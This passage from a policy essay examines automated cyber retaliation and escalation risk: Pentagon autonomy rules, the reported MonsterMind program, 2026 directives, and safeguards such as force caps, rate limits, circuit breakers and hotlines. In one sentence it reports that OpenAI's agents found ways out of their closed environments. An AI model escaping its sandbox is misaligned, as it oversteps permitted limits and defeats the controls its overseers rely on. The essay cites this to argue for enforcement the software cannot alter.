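The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, as the earlier version did, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A drone that picks its own targets therefore has to pass a review that a program like Stuxnet, which also destroys machinery, does not. The Pentagon may have a separate rule for cyber operations, but it doesn't appear to have published one. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* adds that the directive doesn't bind the CIA.

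The best-known claim about automatic retaliation came from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency. In August 2014 he told WIRED that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind to recognise foreign attacks from patterns in internet traffic and block them. He said it could also strike back without human involvement. He objected that attackers can fake where an attack comes from, which is the second link of the flash-war argument. His account appears to be the only public evidence of the program, and it's unclear whether MonsterMind was ever used or whether the part that struck back ever existed.

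Recent American policy leans towards more delegation. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a targeting doctrine from April 2026 that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but it also warns against relying on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, so this is compatible with what the doctrine foresees.

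In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version had been publicly reported by December, so it is unknown whether the update will keep the exemption for cyber weapons.

An executive order from the same month addresses AI and cybersecurity directly. A summary from the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) warns of AI that can carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says the order requires agencies to set up classified tests for advanced models and a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. Officials can use such tests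 to learn what a model can do, but the tests don't determine who may authorize it to attack.

### Safeguards against escalation

A preset limit on force can restrain both sides even if only one adopts it. Suppose one side answers each attack with 1.5 times the force it received, but never exceeds a fixed maximum. If the other side replies with 0.8 times the force it receives, it never exceeds 80% of that maximum. This works only if the first side keeps to its limit in practice and the second responds only to the first side's attacks.

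Limits on real software have a mixed record. Stuxnet's checks on the equipment it attacked mostly worked, but its limits on spreading did not keep it out of other countries. OpenAI's agents found ways out of the closed environments they ran in. If software can look for ways around a limit, the limit has to be enforced by something the software can't change.

Rate limits could give people time to intervene. If one side's software may strike back only once an hour, the 20 replies take about ten hours instead of three minutes. This is true even if the other side has no limit, because its software has nothing new to answer between those strikes. The limit needn't apply to blocking, so it wouldn't weaken the defence. The best evidence comes from Twycross and Williamson's throttle, which contained Nimda on a test network of 16 machines, but nobody seems to have published a test of a rate limit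 on retaliation.

Automatic stops have the strongest supporting evidence, but that evidence comes from financial markets. Scharre points out in Foreign Policy (2018) that regulators can take a stock offline when its price moves too fast, while battlefields have no such circuit breakers. During the 2010 crash, a five-second halt in one widely traded futures contract was enough for its price to stop falling and start recovering.

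A badly designed stop can make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that ended the day's share trading after a 7% fall. It halted trading twice in its first week, and regulators abandoned it, partly because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before the halt.

A financial exchange can halt all trading at once, but no one has that power over two hostile states. Each would have to stop its own software and trust the other to do the same. An attacker that knew what triggered the stop could also set it off and strike while the defences were paused. A state can reduce this danger by stopping only its counterattacks and continuing to block incoming attacks.

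Reversible responses make mistakes less harmful, which matters most when attribution is uncertain. An operator can lift a wrongly placed block within seconds, whereas the computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage often needed repair by hand. Decades of use on networks provide good evidence that automatic blocks work in defence. Counterattacks are harder to reverse. Someone who disables a stranger's server can't tell what depended on it, and restoring it later doesn't undo harm such as a missed emergency call.

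Governments have also agreed on ways to contact each other. In a 2013 agreement, the United States and Russia set up a direct line for cyber incidents. In October 2016 the United States used a channel from that agreement to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. In 2024 the United Nations opened a directory of officials whom other states can contact. The 2016 warning shows that a message can get through, but it concerned a campaign that had lasted for months. OpenAI and Hugging Face had every reason to cooperate, yet they needed three days after their first contact to realise that they were investigating the same attack. A hotline could help leaders prevent a second exchange, but the first would be over before they could use it.
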